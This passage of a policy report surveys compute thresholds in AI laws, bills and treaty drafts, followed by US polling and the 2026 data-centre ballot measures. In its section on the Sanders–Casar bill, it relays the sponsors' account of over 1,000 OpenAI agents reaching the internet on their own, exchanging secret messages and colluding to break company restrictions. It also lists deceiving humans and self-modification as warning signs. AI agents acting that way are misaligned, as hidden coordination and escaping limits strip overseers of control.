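The EU AI Act has rules for "general-purpose" models, which can do a wide range of tasks, and stricter rules for those with "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes systemic risk when a model's cumulative training compute exceeds $10^{25}$ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross this threshold, so the two weeks can start before training ends. The developer may argue that its model is an exception. Unless the Commission agrees, the developer must test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

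The Commission can also put a model below the presumption's threshold in the systemic-risk class after weighing the seven criteria in Annex XIII, which include parameter count, training data, test results and the number of business users in Europe. Under recital 98, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data counts as general-purpose. That parameter count is a hundredth of the 100-billion-parameter example at the start of this report, and it only helps decide whether the Act's basic rules apply. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission switched to compute for this purpose too, with an indicative threshold of $10^{23}$ FLOP for models that can generate language, images or video.

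Article 93 of the Act comes close to a cap. It lets the Commission tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who refuse. The Commission needs reasons specific to the model, so a FLOP count alone would not be enough.

American rules have mostly used a threshold ten times higher. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, a level that no publicly known model had reached. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was $10^{23}$. The order also defined a class of "dual-use foundation models" that had at least "tens of billions of parameters", but the reporting duty depended on the amount of compute. President Trump revoked the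 order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

In January 2025 the Commerce Department reused the threshold of $10^{26}$ operations from Biden's order in an export rule, which required a licence to send abroad the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with at least that much computation. The rule exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, so it would have covered fewer models as open models improved, even if the threshold stayed the same. The department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. A December 2024 bill in the U.S. Congress to create an AI safety review office used another number from Biden's order, a computing capacity of $10^{20}$ operations per second, to define which data centres it covered. That capacity is roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, more than 6,000 times the largest cluster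 that Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep unmonitored.

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It applied to models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations and more than 100 million dollars to train. Their developers would have needed a safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but in September 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. SB 53 keeps the $10^{26}$ threshold and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards it. Developers above the threshold must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above 500 million dollars must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

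New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a similar rule against releasing dangerous models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law, and those amendments removed the rule against release. The act takes effect in January 2027. In both California and New York, the legislature voted to forbid the release of models that posed too great a risk, but the state ended up with a disclosure law after the governor objected. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also uses a threshold to trigger duties, requiring risk management from $10^{26}$ FLOP.

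If most of the Claude models of 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP, as Kaplan disclosed, a law that applied the American threshold only to each model's total would already miss many of the year's strongest models. SB 53 is less exposed to this problem because its revenue test and planning duties apply to the company, and one model above the threshold is enough to trigger those duties.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

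Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), on 29 September 2025. The bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and weights. Nobody could release a covered model, for sale or as a free download, without complying. The penalty would be at least one million dollars a day.

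The bill sets no standard that a model must meet before release, so it stops short of a licensing system. The department would test a model, give the developer a formal report on its risks and recommend ways to contain them. A developer that cooperated fully and received an alarming report could still release the model the next day. The release ban applies to developers that refuse testing, and the bill defines "deploy" to cover only access outside the developer's custody. A company could therefore keep using an untested model internally, though it would still owe the daily fine for staying out of the programme. At the minimum rate, the fine comes to 365 million dollars a year, which a company with billions in revenue could accept as a business expense.

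S. 2938 also defines artificial superintelligence. To qualify, a system must be able to work autonomously for long stretches in pursuit of broad objectives, "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, and potentially be able to modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. The bill doesn't prohibit such a system, but it would require the Secretary of Energy to help Congress judge whether one is likely and to draw up options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization". Within 360 days the secretary would have to recommend permanent rules on licensing and other subjects. The testing programme would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

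### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders introduced his bill in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. The bill would place a temporary pause on models above a numerical threshold and a permanent ban on systems that fit a written description.

#### The pause

The pause applies to "advanced" AI systems. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the House bill generally defines these as systems trained with at least $10^{25}$ integer or floating-point operations, and the secretary of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the figure every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not already on the market.

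By the compute estimates in the previous section, GPT-4, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1-405B are all above the threshold, while Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, at about $3 \times 10^{24}$, are below it. American companies could therefore keep adapting and selling those two Chinese models but could not fine-tune their own flagship products. The rule against modification might also make models less safe, because developers often use further training to fix a model that misbehaves, and a strict reading would forbid this even while people were still using the model.

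The pause has no fixed end date. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that it would begin at once and end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Both conditions depend on the administration in office rather than on progress in making AI safe, unlike the "broad scientific consensus" required in the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*. A president who disliked the pause could hire quickly and write minimal rules, while one who wanted it to last could leave posts empty. Even ordinary vacancies might keep the department from ever counting as "fully staffed".

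After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would submit plans before development and get final approval before public release. The number would then become a strict trigger threshold, and a regulator could refuse approval. Executive Order 14409, Trump's order on AI, rules out this kind of licensing.

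#### The permanent ban

The wording of the ban changed during September. The summary that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. The accompanying press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, referred to systems that "surpass human intelligence". When they introduced the bill, their definition was an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Stan's account of the bill text has the same wording except for "most domains or tasks". The Los Angeles Times shortened the definition to a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, omitting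 the "most domains" condition.

The September changes made the ban narrower. A system that only equals people would have met the first version's test but not the introduced version's, and "most domains" is harder to satisfy than "a broad range". The two bills in Congress also combine their tests differently. S. 2938 counts a system as superintelligence only if it shows all three characteristics. The Sanders–Casar bill requires only that a system exceed people or be able to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government.

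Whether existing models already exceed people "across most domains" depends on which people they are compared with. Current models can probably outdo an average adult at most written tasks, from translation to programming to university mathematics, but they don't outdo the best specialist in every field. The *Statement on Superintelligence* avoids the problem by comparing AI with all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The sponsors' published definition names no comparison group, so a regulator, and eventually a court, would have to choose one. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* treats superintelligence as theoretical, unlike today's chatbots, which is the natural reading if the comparison is with experts but much less obviously right if it is with the average adult.

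Existing models are more likely to fall under another of the bill's provisions. Casar told reporters that it bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", and Roll Call lists three of these: the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign for the department to watch. If the stricter account is right, the sponsors' own evidence suggests that the ban would cover products already in use. Their first press release describes a breach that came to light in July, in which over 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. In their second, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*,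 they say that AI models can create new viruses and automate research into smarter AI.

Casar also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he hoped for medical breakthroughs, so he clearly intends a narrow reading. A regulator could apply that reading by setting a minimum level for each ability, such as help with a weapon well beyond what a textbook gives. Recursive self-improvement, which Casar calls a critical target of the bill, needs a minimum level too. An AI that rewrites itself without any human involvement is easy to classify, but a laboratory where AI does a growing share of the research and people approve the results is harder. METR found evidence of the latter at Anthropic.

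The day before Sanders introduced the bill, Trump told the UN General Assembly that American government documents would from then on use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". If agencies follow the instruction, the executive branch will use the same term for all AI that the bill uses for what it would ban.

#### Penalties and powers

The prohibition covers developing, deploying, acquiring and distributing superintelligence. Company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could face fines and up to 20 years in prison, a term the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. A company could forfeit assets and intellectual property connected with the violation and lose its authorisation to operate, which the sponsors call the "corporate death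 penalty". The department could order a dangerous system off the internet, have it modified or disabled, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

With penalties this heavy, the choice between a number and a description matters legally, because American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague to tell people what it forbids. A developer can calculate before training whether a run will reach $10^{25}$ operations, but cannot know in advance whether the resulting model will outperform people in most domains. The recklessness standard reduces this problem, since prosecutors would have to show that the accused ignored a serious risk, which would be hardest to show for a developer that crossed the line by surprise.

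Critics have focused on what happens abroad. The bill would make it American policy to seek agreements and export controls that prevent superintelligence everywhere, but the domestic pause would take effect without them. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory pause without an international agreement. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but declined to endorse the ban and asked for "a more measured approach". In March 2026 Sanders had introduced a different kind of bill, which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. That would limit the supply of computing without restricting any particular model, and companies could keep training on the machines they already had.

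### Treaty drafts

Treaty drafts have proposed an outright ban above a compute threshold, but they differ widely on where to set it. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's 2023 draft for a global compute cap made the ban its main provision and left the threshold for the parties to agree on. Al Ramiah and colleagues rely on an expert panel to keep revising the limit. Scher and colleagues chose $10^{24}$ FLOP. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposed $10^{27}$ FLOP in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, together with a limit of $10^{20}$ FLOP/s on the computing used to run a model.

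These figures differ because the proposals have different aims. Scher and colleagues want a wide safety margin, so they set the limit below models that people already use and accept that it will stop many harmless ones. Aguirre wants to keep powerful AI tools but prevent systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above human level. His training cap is about 15 times the estimated training compute of GPT-5, which allows existing products and leaves room for larger ones.

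The lenient treaty's cap is 1,000 times higher than the strict treaty's. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the slowest estimate, developers would need 6.3 years to make up that difference without using more compute. They would need three years if it grows tenfold a year, and about 20 months if it grows sixtyfold. After that time, a training run at the strict cap would produce a model as capable as the most powerful one the lenient treaty allows today.

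The events of 2026 are evidence against the higher figure. Amodei and the sponsors of the American bill were alarmed by models from the current generation, and most of Anthropic's models from that year used less than a tenth of Aguirre's limit. A cap at $10^{27}$, by itself, would have allowed them all. The lower figure would have forbidden most of them, along with ordinary models that have caused no alarm, so governments would find it much harder to agree on. I think Scher and colleagues' proposal is more consistent if the aim is to stop progress near the present level, and Aguirre's number makes sense only alongside the limit on running speed and other rules.

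The table sets out the instruments in this section. FLOP figures refer to training compute.

| Instrument | Quantity and number | Effect above the number | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over $10^{25}$ FLOP | Notify, test, reduce risks, report incidents | In force |
| Executive Order 14110 | Over $10^{26}$ FLOP, or $10^{23}$ for biological models | Report to the federal government | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
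| US export rule on weights | $10^{26}$ FLOP, closed models | Obtain a licence to export the weights | Rescinded in 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | Over $10^{26}$ FLOP and 100 million dollars in training cost | Safety plan, and no release at unreasonable risk | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Over $10^{26}$ FLOP, with more duties above 500 million dollars in revenue | Publish safety documents, report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
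| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Over $10^{26}$ FLOP, with a company revenue test | Similar to SB 53 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | $10^{26}$ FLOP | Assess and manage risks | In force since January 2026 |
| S. 2938 | Over $10^{26}$ FLOP | Take part in federal tests before release | Not enacted |
| S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 | At least $10^{25}$ FLOP | Stop during the pause, then obtain a charter and approval | In committee |
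| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Over $10^{24}$ FLOP | Ban | Draft |
| Aguirre's proposal | $10^{27}$ FLOP, and $10^{20}$ FLOP/s for running a model | Ban | Proposal |

### Objections to writing a number into law

Newsom gave the best-known objection to numerical thresholds when he vetoed SB 1047. He warned that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous. Drafters can respond by giving officials discretion alongside the number, as the EU did in Annex XIII, or by adding a ban on particular abilities, as Sanders and Casar did. Either addition removes some of the certainty that made a number attractive, because a developer just under the threshold no longer knows whether the law covers its model until an official has examined the finished version.

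Rules also need to define which training counts, because many developers build on someone else's model. SB 53 adds the compute used in later training to the original total. The Commission's guidelines instead set out who is responsible, generally treating a company that modifies another's model as its provider once the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Neither rule handles distillation well, because the student model's training total leaves out the compute used to train its teacher.

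The usual reply to the complaint that numbers go out of date is that officials can update them, but whether they should raise or lower a threshold depends on its purpose. If it is meant to track a fixed level of danger, it has to fall as algorithms improve. By the slowest estimate of algorithmic progress, the EU's figure would need to be about $7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP by December 2026 to cover models as capable as those it covered when the Act became law in mid-2024. If the threshold is meant to cover only the most advanced models, it should rise with the industry's spending, because $10^{25}$ FLOP gets cheaper every year and that figure will eventually cover companies far from the frontier. A single figure can't serve both purposes. For a cap, tracking a fixed level of danger matters more, and lowering a cap takes legal permission away from companies that had it the year before.

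The laws and bills also differ in who can change the number and how quickly. The European Commission can amend its threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. The Sanders–Casar bill would have a cabinet secretary update the number every year. Under S. 2938, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress approved it in a joint resolution that became law. California's Department of Technology will review SB 53's definitions annually from 2027 and recommend changes to the legislature. Even at the slowest estimated rate of progress, the annual procedure would lag, and a joint resolution could take longer than the change that prompted it.

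Fast updating is a problem when prison terms depend on the number, because a secretary who lowered the threshold from $10^{25}$ to $3 \times 10^{24}$ could make lawful work a crime without a vote in Congress. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a similar power, under a law that let the Attorney General temporarily add drugs to the list of controlled substances. That law required specific findings about each drug's danger to the public, so an AI statute would probably be easier to defend in court if it put comparable conditions on the secretary.

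In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the companies that spend the most on AI research instead of classifying models. Serious risks can arise from a company's unreleased models, its security and its internal use of AI, none of which depends on one model's FLOP count. Spending is also easy to audit and hard to hide. SB 53 partly follows this approach with its revenue test. But regulating only the biggest spenders could miss a small company that builds a strong model, which becomes easier as training gets cheaper, or that downloads one and removes its safeguards.

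Company thresholds work for duties such as publishing a safety plan or admitting inspectors, which a large organisation can manage and a small one often can't, but they work badly for a cap. If a rule barred only rich companies from training above $10^{25}$ FLOP, a newcomer with fewer customers and probably fewer safety staff could still legally train the same model, and a big company could pay it to do so.

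## Surveys and votes

No law in force stops a developer from building a bigger model, but most Americans tell pollsters they want something close to that. In early September 2026, Data for Progress polled more than 1,300 likely voters on the Sanders–Casar proposal to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Common Dreams reported that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it, with majorities among Democrats (72%), independents (70%) and Republicans (63%). Two months later, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, which house the chips that run AI models, and favoured limits in 40 of them. People's opinions on AI are less firm than the poll percentages suggest, and the local votes had at least as much to do with electricity bills as with AI.

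### What Americans tell pollsters

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans would rather slow AI down than stop it, based on a poll of 2,051 adults that CBS and YouGov conducted on 16–18 September 2026. Most respondents also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

Other pollsters got similar results that autumn. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports on a survey of 2,140 adults conducted on 24–28 September by the AP-NORC Center, which is run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. It found that 64% of adults and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, while 8% of adults thought it was too slow. Reuters and Ipsos asked 1,277 adults directly about a slowdown, and 55% called it a good thing and 13% a bad one, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans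 say AI firms not doing enough*. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports on an October survey of 2,545 adults by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, in which 57% said AI was bad for society and two-thirds said the federal government was doing too little to regulate it.

The ABC poll also asked which dangers people considered a high risk. Hacking came first at 73%, followed by job losses at 65%. Only 33% named human extinction, the danger that most concerns the people who drafted the strictest caps. A limit on model size might reduce the risk of hacking, but it would protect jobs only indirectly, because companies can replace workers with existing models.

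In late September, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters about superintelligence, which it described as AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% believed humans would keep little or no control over it.

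Support for slowing down isn't new. In 2023, shortly after the *Pause Giant AI Experiments* letter, YouGov found 58–61% of Americans in favour of a pause, depending on the wording. General opinion of AI has worsened more clearly. Birnbaum's *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (2026) reports that a Quinnipiac University phone poll of 1,397 adults in March 2026 found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from a year earlier. Even so, people were using AI more, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

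### How wording moves the numbers

Much of the variation between polls comes from the answer choices. The table pairs 2026 polls on the same subject. Nearly everyone picked a side in the polls in the middle column, while respondents to those in the right-hand column could avoid doing so. The polls on AI's effect on society are from ABC and Reuters. Those on local data centres are from Quinnipiac and the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which offered a neutral answer. Those on the parties are from AP-NORC and Fox News, which reported its survey of 1,001 registered voters in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*.

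| Subject | Most respondents picked a side | Respondents could stay out |
|---|---|---|
| AI is bad for society | 57% | 39% |
| Opposed to a local data centre | 65% | 49% |
| Better party on AI | Democrats 51%, Republicans 46% | Democrats 23%, Republicans 21%, neither 39% |

Roughly one in six adults seem to oppose AI or a data centre when pollsters ask them to pick a side, but otherwise have no firm view. A lobbying campaign would target these people.

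Most respondents still favor caution on AI when pollsters mention competition with China. In the Reuters poll, 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% said it was more important for the United States to stay ahead. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a similar split, eight in ten to two in ten, from a Fox News survey that offered a choice between a "careful approach" and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. These questions make caution easy to choose, since hardly anyone opposes being careful. In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked a harder question, telling 2,702 registered voters that stricter rules might hand the lead to China. A majority still chose the rules, according to Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. But the same firm had found a year earlier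 that most voters also wanted to keep that lead, and CBS's respondents agreed that the United States must outpace China. None of these pollsters asked what people would want if the United States stopped and China carried on.

A poll's sponsor also matters. In one week of November 2025, two organisations polled voters on federal preemption, meaning a US federal law that overrides state laws, and each found support for its own side. *National Tracking Poll* (2025), from the industry association TechNet, surveyed 1,978 registered voters and reported that 75% wanted a single national AI policy. The advocacy group Demand Progress, which was campaigning against preemption, commissioned a poll of 2,257 likely voters in which 70% of Democrats and 79% of independents wanted Democratic leaders to oppose preemption. Both results may be accurate, since the same bill could create a single national policy,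 which sounds orderly, and ban state AI laws, which sounds like a loss.

The highest figures for a pause come from organisations that favour limits or progressive policies. The 68% came from Data for Progress, a progressive firm. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the 2023 letter, found that just under two-thirds of adults favoured an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. The comparable figures from news organisations and commercial firms are 55% and 58%, though the questions differ. Pollsters working for a party also have their own aims. ITIF, a technology think tank that receives money from technology companies, complained in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) that the stated aim of a report by Blue Rose Research was to find the AI rhetoric that most increases support for Democrats.

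#### Experiments on wording

Comparing polls from different firms mixes the effect of wording with differences in samples and dates. Rethink Priorities, a research group, came closer to isolating the effect of wording in April 2023, when it repeated YouGov's question about the pause letter with 2,444 adults. YouGov had told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. Rethink Priorities changed "more than 1,000" to "some" and found 51% support, at least seven points lower than YouGov had, with 25% opposed.

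In late 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues randomly assigned 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to read either a three-paragraph statement about automation and AI from an invented politician or no statement (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026). A pessimistic version, which predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points. A balanced version raised it by 4 points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The difference of about nine points between the pessimistic and optimistic versions would not overturn the 64% majority who wanted intervention to begin with, but it would be enough to put a 55% majority for a slowdown in doubt. In a study of 2,142 Americans, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta similarly found that reading about AI's environmental benefits reduced support for regulation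 (*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, 2025).

The best evidence that public support for AI rules holds up after people hear opposing arguments comes from the University of Maryland. In summer 2025, its researchers gave 1,202 adults the case for and against a government test for AI programs that make decisions about things like hiring and healthcare. Between 59% and 69% found the opposing arguments convincing, but majorities still favoured the rules. The university's later surveys of competitive states and districts, summarised in Voice of the People's *Common Ground 2026*, found that large majorities of both parties supported a treaty regulating large-scale AI programs. But a test is much milder than a cap, and nobody seems to have asked a representative sample about a cap at a stated amount of training compute while also presenting the arguments against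 it.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured agreement with regulation that slows AI development separately from agreement with bans, including a global ban on data centres large enough to train AI smarter than humans. The data centre question describes a compute cap, but the paper averaged its answers with those about banning smarter-than-human AI and sentient robots, so the result mixes concern about computing power with concern about robot sentience.

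### Opinion in other countries

Developers could easily avoid a cap that only one country adopts by training abroad, so opinion in other countries matters. The widest comparison is by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, who surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. In their conjoint experiment, respondents chose between two invented proposals whose features varied at random, which lets researchers isolate how much each feature matters. A proposal could put safety or innovation first, leave control with governments or with companies, and work nationally or internationally.

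Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose proposals that put safety first than proposals that put innovation first. This effect was about four times that of either of the other two features. The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, modest in India, and too small in China to distinguish from chance. Chinese, German, British and American respondents wanted governments in charge instead of companies, while Brazilians leaned slightly towards self-regulation.

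A global cap would most need the agreement of China and the United States, but Chinese respondents preferred national to international regulation and Americans had no clear preference. People in the other five countries preferred international regulation. China's elite may also be less worried than the American public. A survey of students at top Chinese universities, described by the Jamestown Foundation, found less support for a pause than either American poll of 2023.

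Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people with high incomes, advanced education and professional or managerial jobs put less weight on safety relative to innovation than everyone else did. Most legislators come from that group, which may be one reason they have moved more slowly than the polls would suggest.

### How much voters care

A majority can want a law for years without getting it if the issue doesn't decide votes. Surveys from 2026 fairly consistently show that AI has become a real concern but ranks well below the cost of living. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reports that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities in Gallup's October poll. In the exit poll published by CBS News (2026), voters most often chose the economy as their single most important issue, followed by the state of democracy.

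In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, a figure repeated in Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* and much other coverage. It doesn't show how the issue ranked against others, because voters can name as many major factors as they like. In the CBS poll, roughly nine in ten named government corruption and about as many named the cost of living. NBC also put AI and data centres into one question, so someone worried only about an electricity bill and someone worried only about superintelligence would have given the same answer.

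Willingness to act is lower still. Battiston and colleagues offered their respondents a choice of real petitions on Change.org, and 43% said they intended to sign one, but only about 3% did. Just over half of the signers chose a balanced petition, which asked governments both to promote AI and to protect workers, rather than the most pessimistic one. The experiment predates the alarms of 2026, and people may be readier to act now, but a few more headlines are unlikely to close so large a gap between intention and action.

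Many voters trust neither party to do a good job on AI. The share was 39% in AP-NORC's September poll and 49% in ABC's October poll, with the Democrats slightly ahead among the rest. This leaves room for a politician of either party to adopt the issue, but few national figures tried before the autumn. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported in August that leading Democrats considering a presidential run were avoiding the question, while midterm candidates, including Republicans, were quicker to back a pause on data centres.

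### The ballot measures of November 2026

The morning after the election, early reports counted 45 ballot measures on data centres. Voters had passed 33 restrictions and rejected one, another six were leading, and five places had posted no results. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) gives the fullest later count, with voters favouring new limits or requirements in 40 of 41 local measures across ten states. Totals vary with what each tracker includes. Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*, cites Ballotpedia's figure for the whole year, which has restrictions winning in 46 of the 47 measures decided by 4 November. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a consultancy's count of 44 restrictions approved in November alone. The sources agree that voters largely favoured restrictions. The one win for developers came in Harwood,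 North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected an extra review for large industrial projects.

The most common restriction, especially in the Midwest, was a cap on a facility's electrical demand, usually 25 megawatts. Some places adopted pauses as short as 180 days. At least six voted for outright bans, and one measure in Kansas prohibits for ten years any data centre that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). About half of all the measures were in Ohio, where 80% of voters in Trenton approved a 25-megawatt cap and 87% in Perry approved a set of restrictions. Voters in Piqua, Ohio, also recalled their mayor and two council members in a dispute over data centres.

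People explaining these votes cite electricity, water and noise first. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) describes residents who were already struggling with rising power bills and distrusted officials for being secretive about projects. Quinnipiac's respondents gave electricity costs, water use and noise as their main reasons. In RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*, 18% cited water, 18% energy and 14% the wider environment, while another 14% said their main objection was to AI itself.

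There is also evidence that some opposition to data centres comes from a dislike of AI itself. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that, in CBS exit polls, voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed a data centre near them, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. In the ABC poll, 66% opposed new data centres anywhere in the country, and 72% opposed one in their own community. If people objected only to noise and water use, they should mind a distant data centre much less than a nearby one. Power prices can explain some of the opposition to distant ones, since they spread beyond one town, but a general dislike of AI probably explains some of it too. The ballot results can't settle this, because a vote for a 25-megawatt cap doesn't record the voter's reason.

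### Megawatts as a limit on compute

A cap on a building's power is a cap on the chips inside it, so a town's 25-megawatt limit is a crude relative of the FLOP/s limits in treaty drafts. It is a very loose one. Counting cooling and the rest of the server, an Nvidia H100 chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so a 25-megawatt site can run about

$$\frac{25{,}000 \text{ kW}}{1.4 \text{ kW}} \approx 18{,}000 \text{ chips.}$$

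If each chip sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP/s, a typical rate in a large training run, the site performs about $7 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP/s. It could reach the Sanders–Casar threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP in about 16 days, repeat GPT-4's training in about five weeks, and reach $10^{26}$ FLOP in a little over five months. Newer chips would be faster because they do more arithmetic per watt. The towns' limit allows more than a thousand times as many chips as the 16 that Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep unmonitored.

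Local rules have had little effect on the national supply. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed three projects totalling 2.3 gigawatts, equal to about 6% of the 38 gigawatts due to come online by 2027. State law usually protects projects that already have their permits, so most of what developers had planned in Ohio will go ahead. The same article says OpenAI and Anthropic are now looking for small sites of 20 to 30 megawatts because their giant ones face delays, and a developer could connect several such sites with the scattered-training methods that Rahman studied. Local limits may also help the companies that built early, because the National Law Review expects existing data centres to face less competition and possibly to charge higher rents.

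State governments have been more cautious than towns. In March 2026, lawmakers in about a dozen states were considering construction bans of a few months to several years. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported little sign that the strictest bans would pass, and most of the bills making progress were modest.

The federal proposal would reach much further. Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez unveiled the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* that month. It covers any site that a company uses to develop or run AI models "at scale", with no minimum size, and any site above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI chips need. No one could start, continue or upgrade such a site until Congress passed laws meeting a long list of conditions, including one that explicitly ended the moratorium. Those laws would have to require government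 approval of AI products before release, prevent AI from displacing workers, share the industry's wealth with the public, keep data centres from raising power bills and create union jobs.

Three features make this bill a stronger limit on compute than any local vote. It would stop half-finished projects, which local measures mostly leave alone. Its rule on upgrades would probably keep owners from replacing old chips with better ones, because the bill counts equipment and server racks as part of the data centre. The bill would also bar exports of chips for AI use to any country without comparable laws, and probably no country's laws now meet all of those conditions. Because American companies design most of the world's leading AI chips, the export ban might restrict more computing than the halt to construction.

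Even so, the bill would be a poor way to limit the size of models. The 18,000 chips that can train a model with $10^{26}$ FLOP in five months draw less than a thousandth of the power due to come online by 2027. A company with a fixed stock of chips could still train a bigger model by running them for longer or by diverting chips from customers and experiments, and better algorithms would keep increasing what those chips could do. A freeze would mainly make AI scarcer and more expensive to use, and slow the experiments laboratories use to find improvements. Because it would affect ordinary users most, it is poorly suited to stopping the next and most dangerous model. It does roughly what people who object to power bills and the general pace of change want, which helps explain why it has attracted wider support in election campaigns than a cap on models.

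Mollenkamp, in *Data center moratorium pitched as counter to AI impacts*, judged the bill unlikely to advance under a Republican Congress.

### Campaign money

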